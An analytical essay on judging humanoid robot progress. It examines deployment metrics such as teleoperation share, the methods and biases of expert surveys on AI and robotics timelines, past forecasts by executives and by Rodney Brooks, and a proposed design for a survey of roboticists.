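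Galbot's pharmacy robot is a useful case because a journalist timed it. During a visit in May, Understanding AI's reporter found that the robot took around 40 seconds to put each box into the delivery chute. Galbot says that newer installations are twice as fast. Even 20 seconds is slow for taking a box off a shelf, but the robot may be worth having if orders arrive steadily through the night. It also needs five minutes of training for each new product, so a warehouse that added 20 products a week would need about 100 minutes of training a week.

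BMW's pilot with Figure's older humanoid lasted ten months at a plant in South Carolina. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. The figures come from BMW, which has less reason to exaggerate than Figure but also benefits if the pilot looks successful.

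### What deployment figures leave out

Companies choose sites where their robots are likely to succeed. According to Understanding AI, almost every humanoid deployment involves a task too varied for conventional machines but not for current AI. The roboticist Chris Paxton notes that a large share of these tasks fall into four types: picking up and placing fairly rigid objects, turning packages, packing boxes and folding clothes. A high success rate on these tasks therefore doesn't show how well robots would do at physical work in general.

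Employers also change the site to suit the robot. BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage. Vulcan moves very little and works in an area without people, and Stretch needs an employee to bring it to the right place. Vulcan works at close to human speed on each operation and can exceed a person's output over a long shift because it takes no breaks. That comparison is fair for Amazon, which can design a warehouse around the robot, but not for a home kitchen, where the robot would have to work around people.

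Remote help is harder to see. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but it also says many unusual situations required teleoperation. Vulcan calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Neither practice is a flaw in a commercial service, but someone who hears only that a robot worked for six months could easily assume it worked alone.

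Rivière and Denain sometimes infer high reliability from the fact that customers keep using a robot. For underwater inspection vehicles, they conclude that reliability must be well above 99%. The inference is fairly strong there because people can't easily help a machine deep under the sea. It is much weaker for a robot in a laundry or an office, where a nearby employee can refold a towel or free a stuck wheel without recording the intervention.

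Failed deployments are the hardest to find. Companies usually announce new customers but have little reason to announce that a customer returned the robots. If ten pilots begin and only two continue, the published results may all come from those two.

### Figures companies should publish

Companies could answer most of these questions with data they probably already collect. The two most important figures are interventions per hour of robot work and the share of that time a person spends teleoperating.

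Neither the number of interventions nor the share of time under teleoperation is enough alone. If a person takes control at the start of an eight-hour shift and steers until the end, that counts as only one intervention, even though the robot was teleoperated 100% of the time. A robot that needs a ten-second correction every two minutes is teleoperated only about 8% of the time, but somebody has to watch it constantly.

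Suppose a robot needs 12 interventions in an eight-hour shift, and a remote operator spends five minutes on each (the numbers are invented). The robot then needs 1.5 interventions an hour and is teleoperated 12.5% of the time. One operator could serve eight such robots at most, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. A buyer could use these figures to work out how much human labour the robot saves.

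The company should count any remote command, physical help, manual reset or repair as an intervention. It should list automatic resets separately, since they take time but no labour.

| Figure | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| All attempts and failures, by type | A dropped towel costs less than a broken glass |
| Hours worked by each robot | A group's total can hide frequent replacements |
| Correct results per hour | Items handled may include mistakes |
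| Set-up and training time for each site and new object | A fast robot may need weeks of preparation |
| Changes made to the site | The buyer may not be able to make them |
| Deployments started, continued and ended | Successful sites may be a small minority |

An outside auditor should check a random sample of shifts against complete recordings. In a home, the householder would have to agree to the recording. A log of when operators connected would reveal much less about private life than video.

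These figures will matter most for robots in homes. 1X planned to begin delivering NEO in the United States in 2026, but nobody appears to have confirmed a delivery by late November. The company says the first robots will do only basic chores by themselves, and it has blocked cooking entirely. Families with young children can't take part in its test programme, so the first results from real homes will leave out some of the hardest homes. Understanding AI expects early home deployments to be quite limited, and some to depend heavily on teleoperation. If 1X published NEO's teleoperated share each month, customers could see whether the robot was coming to rely less on its operators.

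## Asking experts how far there is to go

Tests of current robots show how large the gap is, but not how long it will take to close. Surveys usually ask experts when machines will reach human level, when machines will be able to do a specific task, or what share of the distance to human level the expert's own subfield has covered (*fractional progress*). Depending on the question, the resulting dates can differ by decades or even centuries.

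The economist Robin Hanson chose to ask researchers about fractional progress because they have seen it happen. Someone who has worked on robotic grasping for 20 years knows how much it has improved, but has no special knowledge of what other laboratories will discover in 2045. Hanson then calculates a forecast by extending the past rate into the future. He calls this an "outside view" calculation, meaning that it doesn't depend on any account of how researchers will solve the remaining problems.

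An expert who is asked for a date can allow for a promising new method or a large increase in investment, which the arithmetic leaves out. Asking about a specific task makes the answer easier to score later, but a robot that folds laundry may still be unable to do much else.

### Hanson's survey

Hanson began with his own estimate in 2012. In the areas of AI he knew best, those to do with probability, he thought researchers had covered about 5 to 10% of the distance in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. Between 2012 and 2017, he put the question to about 15 experts he met socially. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page that this forecasting research group later updated, lists their answers, including these:

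| Subfield | Year asked | Progress in 20 years | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
| Robotics | 2016 | 5% | Faster |
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | About none |
| Early human vision processing | 2014 | 5% | Slower |
| Language | 2016 | 10% | Faster |
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | Not given |

The grasping answer came from Aaron Dollar and the robotics answer from Jeff Legault. One person can't represent a field, but the order of the answers has held up well: machines learned to converse long before they could handle objects reliably. (The page's introduction says that only one respondent saw acceleration, but its table now marks four, including both roboticists. The introduction probably predates the later answers.)

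### Turning a share into years

If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years, its average speed is f/T per year and it has 1 − f left to cover. At that speed,

Years remaining = T(1 − f) ÷ f

If robotics has covered 5% of the distance to human level in 20 years, the remaining 95% would take 20 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 380 more years at the same rate, putting human level in 2396. For grasping, even 1% in 20 years would leave another 1,980 years.

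The formula has already done badly on language. An answer of 20% in 2013 implies that machines would reach human level 80 years later, in about 2093. Language models passed a three-party Turing test in 2025. The test doesn't cover everything people do with language, but few researchers would now expect the rest to take until the 2090s.

The main problem is assuming a steady pace. Suppose robotics covered 5% of the distance in 20 years while its pace doubled every five years. The four five-year periods then contributed about 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.3% and 2.7%. If the doubling continues, the next four contribute 5.3%, 10.7%, 21.3% and 42.7%, bringing the total to 85%, and the last 15% takes about one more year. The same answer of 5% therefore implies about 21 more years, instead of 380 at a steady pace.

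For any doubling time D, the formula becomes

Years remaining = D × log₂[1 + (1 − f)/f × (1 − 2^(−T/D))]

If the pace of progress doubles every five years, covering 1% of the distance in the past 20 years implies about 33 more years, compared with 1,980 at a steady pace. Both roboticists told Hanson that progress was speeding up, so the formula that assumes a steady pace contradicts part of their answers. But neither gave a rate, and nobody can count on the acceleration behind the 21-year figure, which requires robotics to be advancing 16 times as fast in 20 years as it is today.

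The percentage is also vague. An expert who says 5% might have said 3% or 8% on another day, and at a steady pace those answers imply 647 and 230 years. The question doesn't define a unit of distance, so half the distance could mean half the tasks, half the success rate or half the research effort.

### Why AI Impacts' own survey gave 36 years

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest, then estimated how much of the distance between its state when they joined and the point at which "AI software" would do its tasks about as well as people had been covered so far. Because the question specified software, a roboticist could reasonably answer it about control and leave out the robot's hands.

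AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) converts the answers from both surveys into years from 2020. It assumes a steady pace of progress and counts human-level AI as reached when the median subfield reaches it.

| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone analysed | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the area | 8 | 142 |
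| 2016 survey, ten or more years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under ten years | 69 | 24 |

Hanson's median of 372 years looks more precise than it is. An answer of 5% in 2012 implies 380 years, minus the eight that had passed by 2020. An answer of 10% in 2012 would have given 172.

Experience explains part of the difference between the surveys. Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. Applying the same rule to the 2016 survey raises its median from 36 years to 142, which makes Hanson's figure less than three times as large, rather than ten times. However, eight people are too few to show how large the effect is.

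AI Impacts offers two reasons why veterans' answers might imply longer waits. Most of the progress may have been recent, or newcomers may overrate what they have seen. If most of the progress was recent, their answers can differ even when everyone judges the past correctly. In the doubling example, someone with 20 years in robotics reports 5% progress, which implies 380 more years. A colleague who arrived five years ago saw only the last 2.7 points, which implies about 178 more years for the remaining 95. Both estimates are far longer than the 21 years that the example assumes.

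In that example, the veteran's estimate is about twice the newcomer's, but in the survey it was almost six times as large. Sharper acceleration, newcomers' optimism or chance could explain the rest of the difference. Acceleration was probably a large part of it, since 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 10% said it had been faster in the first.

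The subfields differed too. Hanson's list included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, while the 2016 survey covered only machine-learning researchers, whose part of AI was then improving fastest. This probably shortened the 2016 estimates. If human-level AI also needs progress in the slower subfields, the 36-year estimate doesn't account for some of the hardest work.

The analysis also appears to contain an error. It used 107 responses, but it reports 69 from people who named machine learning as a whole and 70 from people who named a narrower subfield, which adds up to 139. The experience groups do add up to 107, and the group with under ten years of experience also has 69 people, so someone may have copied that number into the wrong place. Until AI Impacts explains the total, the medians of 32 years for the whole field and 44 years for narrower subfields deserve little weight.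 They are also odd, because machine learning as a whole shouldn't reach human level before its typical subfield.

AI Impacts asked the fractional question again in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a median projection of 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from asking directly about human-level performance at all tasks. In 2016, both methods gave 2056. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but a researcher's outlook could influence both answers, and other date questions in 2016 gave less consistent results.

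### How wording moves a date

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and randomly gave them one of two versions of each date question. In the *fixed-probabilities* version, researchers estimated how many years it would be until an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the *fixed-years* version, they estimated the chance that the event would happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

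Answers to the fixed-probabilities version implied a 50% chance of human-level performance at all tasks within 17 years, while answers to the fixed-years version implied 34 years. Respondents were assigned to the versions at random, so the difference must come almost entirely from how the question was asked. The published date of 2047 combines the two versions. It would have been around 2040 with only the fixed-probabilities version, or 2057 with only the fixed-years version. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

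The difference between tasks and occupations is even larger. The survey defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point when they can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions include physical work and are about what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it.

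| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation at about the time they can do every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon's hands may remind people of obstacles they might not think of when asked about "every task". If so, the later dates for occupations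 may partly reflect more careful thought about physical work, though the survey can't confirm this.

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which covers the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The survey included 1,580 researchers, but they answered in December 2024. Their dates therefore predate the robots that learned from one demonstration, the Humanoid Olympics results and the sprint record. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey's date for all tasks, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues.)

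Statistical choices also affect the dates. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must use judgement to fit a curve to each set of answers and to combine the curves. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set and took the mean of the curves. The year 2047 is where that average curve crosses 50%, not the year that a typical researcher wrote down.

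Careless reporting can also change the meaning of an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. Its announcement of the panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events in 2030. An expert who thought rapid progress very unlikely could still answer 23% if they expected some colleagues to be too easily impressed. The institute later corrected the wording in its report.

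### Laundry, Lego and a race

Questions about named tasks avoid some of these problems because everyone can picture the same result. AI Impacts has asked about dozens of tasks, including several physical ones. It counts a task as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to, so a task can be feasible before anyone demonstrates it.

| Physical milestone | Status in late 2026 |
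|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | Not shown, mainly because robots are too slow |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions, without specialised robot hardware | Not shown |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | Probably feasible |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | Not shown |

For laundry, the 2023 respondents saw at least a 50% chance of success within ten years. Robots now fold T-shirts fairly reliably, but the milestone also requires the speed of someone who folds clothes for a living, and some garments still take robots more than ten times as long as a person. A well-funded laboratory might reach professional speed in a year if it worked only on T-shirts, but the milestone covers laundry in general, and jeans and inside-out sleeves would take longer.

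The Lego task is harder to judge because "any Lego set" covers everything from a few large bricks to thousands of small pieces. Robotic assembly of flat-pack furniture, which also involves reading instructions and fitting parts in the right order, is still in early research. A robot that can build whatever Lego set it is given therefore seems unlikely within a year, although bricks are lighter than planks and click into place.

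The 5 km road race looks the closest. A robot beat the human record for 1,500 metres at the Beijing games in August, and the best human runners take just under 13 minutes to run 5 km on the road. A robot would have to run for that long without overheating and cope with corners and uneven surfaces. Engineers with a year and a large budget could probably solve both problems.

Forecasts for named tasks have moved both earlier and later. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15. Their dates for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants also moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. That fits the pattern of machines improving faster at desk work than at physical work. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, and the dates for all 32 moved one year earlier on average.

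A question can be vague even when it names a specific task. A comment under *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes an expert panel from 2020 and 2021 that predicted how much time robots and other machines could save on household tasks. For washing dishes, the panel predicted 47% within ten years. This could mean that machines would do nearly half the work in every home, or all the work in nearly half of homes, and it isn't clear whether ordinary dishwashers count. Counting successful attempts in a set of kitchens would remove the ambiguity.

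Metaculus asks when commercially available robots will be able to build a personal computer on their own, and its forecasters currently estimate February 2030. The task suits a forecast because the parts are standardised and it is easy to check whether the finished computer starts. The standardised parts also make it easier than much physical work, where materials bend and objects vary.

### Definitions that leave out the body

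Many recent surveys define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in ways that require no physical skill. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of *intellectual* tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A researcher could believe that such a system already exists and still think that a robot able to keep house is decades away.

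LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI has the same limitation, because its definition of AGI covers mainly non-physical occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports on the April and May 2026 survey, gives a median of 2047 for superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments.

The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. If an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. So a headline date of 2050 for even odds of AGI would be slightly too early for that expert.

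The Forecasting Research Institute says that another recent round of the survey covered robotics. The answers to its robotics questions would be better evidence about physical skill than the survey's AGI date, provided the questions state clearly what the robots must do.

### A question set for roboticists

A survey of roboticists could combine all three kinds of question, as long as each has a written pass condition. The questions below are for a survey in late 2026, and the brackets mark what the organisers must fill in.

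> 1. Which physical ability have you worked on the longest, and for how many years?
> 2. For that ability, human level means [pass condition]. If the best robot of 2016 scores 0 and human level is 100, what would the best robots of 2021 and today score?
> 3. On the same scale, what would today's best robot body score if an expert teleoperated it?
> 4. *Half the respondents:* In what year will the chance that a robot has met this condition reach 10%, 50% and 90%? *The other half:* What is the chance that a robot will have met it by the end of 2031, 2036 and 2046?
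> 5. What are your answers to question 4 for each of these tasks: [three tasks with pass conditions, such as doing laundry in 20 unfamiliar homes]?
> 6. What have you assumed about funding, new hardware and access to training data?
> 7. What result in the next two years would most change your answers, and by how much?

Question 2 covers the same ten years for everyone, so veterans and newcomers estimate the same thing. Respondents also give a figure for the midpoint, 2021, which shows how much they think the pace has changed. Suppose someone answers 10 for 2021 and 30 for today. By that estimate, the field gained 10 points in the first five years and 20 in the next five, leaving 70 to reach human level. At the ten-year average of three points a year, that would take about 23 years. It would take 17.5 years at the recent pace of four points a year, and about seven if the pace keeps doubling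 every five years.

The organisers should publish all three results, because the respondent's scores don't show which pace will continue. They can then compare the range with the same person's answer to question 4. Someone whose scores imply 7 to 23 years but who gives a 50% date of 2080 may expect the last part to be much harder, and the organisers should ask why.

Question 3 checks whether better control alone could close the gap. If a teleoperated robot would score only 60, the remaining 40 points probably depend on better hardware, and past progress in training policies is a poor guide to how long that hardware will take to develop.

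The organisers should also publish the spread of answers as well as the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI is to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. If roboticists disagreed that much about when robots will be able to do laundry, a single median date would make them look far more certain than they are.

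## Keeping hype and industry interest out of expert estimates

Survey results also depend on who answers. If most of the roboticists who reply own shares in humanoid companies, the median date may be too early, even if the organisers wrote the pass conditions carefully. It helps to separate four sources of error, because each is likely to skew the results in a particular direction and needs its own check.

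| Source of error | Likely direction | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Too early from people who sell the robots, too late from people who sell a rival method | Compare people who hold equity with people in similar jobs who don't |
| Selection into the field | Too early, since few people spend a career on a problem they think hopeless | Compare specialists with researchers in neighbouring fields |
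| Who answers the survey | Unknown in advance | Pursue a random sample of those who didn't reply |
| Publicity | Usually too early | Ask before and after showing everyone the same test results |

### Interests on both sides

Financial interest is easiest to see in chief executives. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that many robots depend on, predicts that humanoids will be "one of the largest industries ever". Elon Musk says Tesla's Optimus could be "the biggest product of all time". Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) quotes both alongside engineers who think robot hands are still too clumsy for most jobs. The executives' predictions can attract investors, customers and staff years before anyone can check them.

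People who doubt humanoids can have a commercial interest too. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, wrote in September 2025 that today's humanoids "will not learn how to be dexterous", however much investors spend on training them. Fortune (2025) calls him one of the field's most prominent sceptics. His current company, Robust AI, sells mobile robots that warehouse workers can steer by a handlebar, and a warehouse that bought humanoids might not need Robust AI's robots. The company has republished his sceptical forecasts, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026), on its website. Erik Nieves, who told Axios that the tiny motors needed for human-level hands "don't exist today", runs Plus One Robotics, which sells software for warehouse robot arms.

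Reputation can bias an expert's estimates just as money can. Hiltzik (2026), in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, writes that Brooks has made deflating such hype one of his missions in life. Someone known for that would find it awkward to announce that humanoids had become good with their hands. None of this shows that Brooks or Nieves is wrong or insincere, but a survey that recorded only the optimists' interests would itself be biased.

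An employer's commercial interest also doesn't determine what its staff will say. Like Huang, Deepu Talla works for Nvidia, which would profit from humanoids. But Talla, its vice-president for robotics, told reporters in Seoul in November 2026 that robots' "brains" were not yet good enough for extremely precise work with five fingers, and that this needed considerable further research. iNews24's *엔비디아 부사장* (2026) reports that he considers driverless cars and warehouse vehicles much closer to commercial use.

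### What surveys show about affiliation

There is little evidence comparing industry and academic respondents. No survey appears to have asked roboticists whether they hold equity and compared the dates predicted by those who do and those who don't, so the best available results come from surveys about AI in general.

The widest gap in forecasts is between company leaders and everyone else. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising results from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, writes that industry leaders predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel expects it to take longer. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), finds that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI laboratories warn about. Those leaders are not a random sample of the industry, because an executive who expects human-level machines in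 2060 has little reason to say so publicly, and journalists have little reason to report it.

Among less prominent people, the differences look small. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents considered three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, they do the dishes as quickly as people, and in the rapid one, they can help in any home or factory. Differences between the groups were much smaller than differences within them. However, the survey was mainly about growth and jobs, so the result may not hold for forecasts of when a robot can fold shirts.

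*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) collected 164 complete responses from people at three AI conferences in 2018. Respondents' median dates did not differ significantly between students, academics, engineers and executives, but with so few people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

People at a conference on human-level AI, which included the annual meeting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), gave earlier dates than people at the two mainstream conferences and were more certain of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2012 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the groups recruited from AGI conferences gave the earliest dates. Those groups supplied more than 40% of the 170 responses, so the survey's overall median of 2040 would probably have been later if they had made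 up a smaller share.

Selection into a field would produce this result, because people who think human-level machines are close have more reason to attend a conference about them. Talking to one another for a week may also make them more confident, and neither survey can separate the two effects. Robotics gatherings have the same problem. Fortune reports that Brooks stayed away from a humanoid industry summit in late 2025, although people there often brought up his essay. A survey of the attendees would have missed the technology's best-known sceptic.

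The effect of publicity is harder to isolate. Much of what people see of robots is promotional. Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026), for example, describes a humanoid giving a preprogrammed wave to a crowd of phone cameras. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a survey by Toby Walsh in which the median date for human-level machines was 2061 among 101 robotics researchers, 2065 among AI researchers, and 2039 among 548 people who had been reading an online article about a poker program's victory over professionals. This is consistent with publicity making estimates earlier, but people who choose to read such articles may already have been optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, however, the general public expected less progress than the experts in about 70% of comparable forecasts.

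### People who don't reply

Most researchers don't answer surveys. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2019. Of these, 524 (20%) replied, and only 296 gave usable forecasts.

A low response rate can, in principle, leave a survey's result very uncertain. Suppose about 20% of the experts surveyed reply, and half of those expect a household robot by 2040. The true share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from about 10%, if no one else expects one, to about 90%, if everyone else does. The real figure is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but we can't tell where it lies from the replies alone.

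Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found that respondents had weaker citation records and were more likely to work in universities. They saw no evidence of "concerning" response bias. That is reassuring about the kinds of people who replied, but their beliefs may still have differed from those of non-respondents. If company researchers expect faster progress and reply less often, the survey's forecast date will be too late, though the small differences between groups in other surveys suggest that the error is modest.

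The team also wrote again to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and could match 49 of them to their old answers. Those 49 people's combined date for a 50% chance of human-level machines had moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date from newly recruited researchers was 2060. With only 49 people, the 14-year shift could be chance. Organisers who want better evidence could choose 100 non-respondents at random, offer them more money and telephone them. If their answers resemble those of the people who had already responded, the low response rate matters much less.

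### Forecasts that were too early

The self-driving promises of 2015 and 2016, none of which were met on time, are the closest precedent for today's claims about humanoids. In December 2015, Musk said that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years, and in October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In August 2016, Ford announced a driverless car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021. A month later, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

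Driverless taxis did arrive, but slowly. Waymo, the leading American service, operated in five major cities in 2025, according to Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and its cars still had remote staff who could give them instructions. Rare events remained a problem. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at junctions that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked the roads. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, argues that research, hype and large-scale deployment move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by expecting those speeds to be the same. Executives used the demonstrations of 2016, which were real evidence about research, to predict deployment.

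Huang's forecast for humanoids has also become much bolder. In March 2025, he said that their widespread use was "a few-years-away problem" rather than five years away, as Reuters' *Nvidia CEO* (2025) reported. At the CES technology show in January 2026, he answered "this year" when asked how long humanoids would take to reach human-level ability.

TechSpot (2026) quotes only those two words of Huang's answer, and they don't define human-level ability. He also said that fine motor skills were "extremely hard", partly because robots lack touch, and that he expected walking to improve first, then grasping, then fine dexterity. His forecast has failed on any reading that includes hands, because no robot was close to human-level dexterity by late November. Someone defending him could still point to the sprint record in August.

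Written publicity can make a stronger claim than the speaker did. In a press release for the same show, Nvidia quoted Huang as saying "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is here". Fortune (2026) noticed that in his speech he said it was "nearly here". Anyone collecting forecasts should record the exact words, the question that prompted them and where they appeared.

Other industry forecasts are still open. Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would sell humanoid robots by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *Elon Musk* (2026). This forecast will be easy to score but reveal little about skill, because Tesla can fulfill it by selling a robot that does very little.

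### Forecasts that were too late

Experts also underestimate progress. Holson had no obvious incentive to do so, but he thought his household challenges were beyond the methods of the time. Physical Intelligence's robots did most of them within four months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made a similar mistake about software. In late 2025, the institute asked the panel to predict the best score an AI would achieve on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

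The programming result is less dramatic than it sounds. According to a note under the announcement, the test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but three different ones between them. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's success rate runs from about 15% to 58%, so the test can't measure the improvement precisely. The pattern across four benchmarks is stronger evidence than the result on any one of them.

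To correct for this, a survey needs its own record of forecasts about physical tasks. Moving every robotics forecast earlier would be a mistake, because all four benchmarks test software, where progress has been fastest, and driverless cars arrived later than forecast.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks is one of the few people on either side who have such a record. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In January 2026, he judged that they had held up pretty well and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

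In mid-2026, he settled seven more before their dates had arrived, most of them in his own favour, including these three:

| Brooks's prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | His reason for settling it early |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to 50 in 2027 |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
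| Delivery robots that carry a package from the vehicle into the house | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

All three judgements look safe. But Brooks writes the predictions, decides what counts and scores the results, which he would presumably object to if a robot company did the same with its own product. He also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but depend on human help that companies don't advertise, and he still wants to count his predictions about them as accurate. He predicted that a driverless taxi with freely chosen pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo arguably offers this already, so his date was too late unless the use of remote staff disqualifies the service. For the 50-city prediction, Brooks relaxed his definition to allow remote staff. An outside judge would have to apply the same definition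 to both predictions.

The format of his predictions also helps his record. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes too soon, so someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have a perfect record for decades. Such predictions can show that a forecaster wasn't too pessimistic, but not that they knew when something would happen. A few of his predictions do have a latest date. For example, he expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, and he concedes that this was too optimistic.

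Brooks's forecast for humanoids has no measurable condition. He predicts that dexterity in robots ready for use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", but two people could disagree about whether the same robot's hands were pathetic. A human-normalised score on a fixed set of hand tasks would settle it. Another of his predictions is easier to test. He expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that could get around almost any American home, and wrote in mid-2026 that there still hadn't been one, because the "homes" in company videos were film sets. In September, Figure tested its robot in 30 real homes. The three chores in that test probably didn't require stairs or narrow passages, so Brooks may still be right, but someone other than him should judge that.

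Still, he has been far more accountable than the executives he criticises. He put dates on his predictions and reviewed them every January in tables that kept the original wording.

### How to run the survey

The organisers should define the population before they recruit anyone. It could be everyone who published at two named robotics conferences in the past three years, plus the technical staff of a listed set of companies. They can then draw people at random from each group. If they recruit from their own contacts or the audience at a humanoid summit, nobody can tell whose opinion the median represents.

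Respondents should state their employer, research funding, consulting work and equity, including unvested options. Some may refuse to give exact amounts, but a range is enough: none, less than a year's salary, or more. They should also state whether they work on a rival method and whether they have ever publicly predicted a date. The last two answers would identify interests like those of Brooks and Nieves.

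Respondents should first answer alone, before any discussion, and company staff need a credible promise that their employer won't see what they wrote. The organisers should wait for these answers before sending everyone the same few pages of evidence, with no videos. These pages should give test results, such as Physical Intelligence's success rates on Holson's tasks, along with the number of trials, the conditions and any human comparison. One known optimist and one known sceptic could check the summary for omissions. Respondents then answer again, and the difference between their two answers shows how much their first dates depended on what they happened to have seen.

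Respondents should explain their dates so that the organisers can spot misunderstandings that the dates alone would not show. Someone who writes "2029, since robots already fold shirts" may be forecasting a demonstration, while someone who writes "2045, because of insurance" is forecasting sales. The organisers can then ask both to reread the pass condition.

Some questions should resolve within a year, so that the organisers can start checking accuracy soon. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four near-term questions for this purpose, two of them about driverless cars. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in spring 2026 how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. For robots, a survey in late 2026 could ask for the chance of each of these by the end of November 2027:

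- A policy succeeds in at least 25% of attempts at RoboDojo's real-world tasks.
- An outside laboratory repeats Figure's test in at least 20 homes and reports a success rate of 70% or more.
- A robot cooks an egg sunny side up and plates it under the rules of Holson's new challenge.

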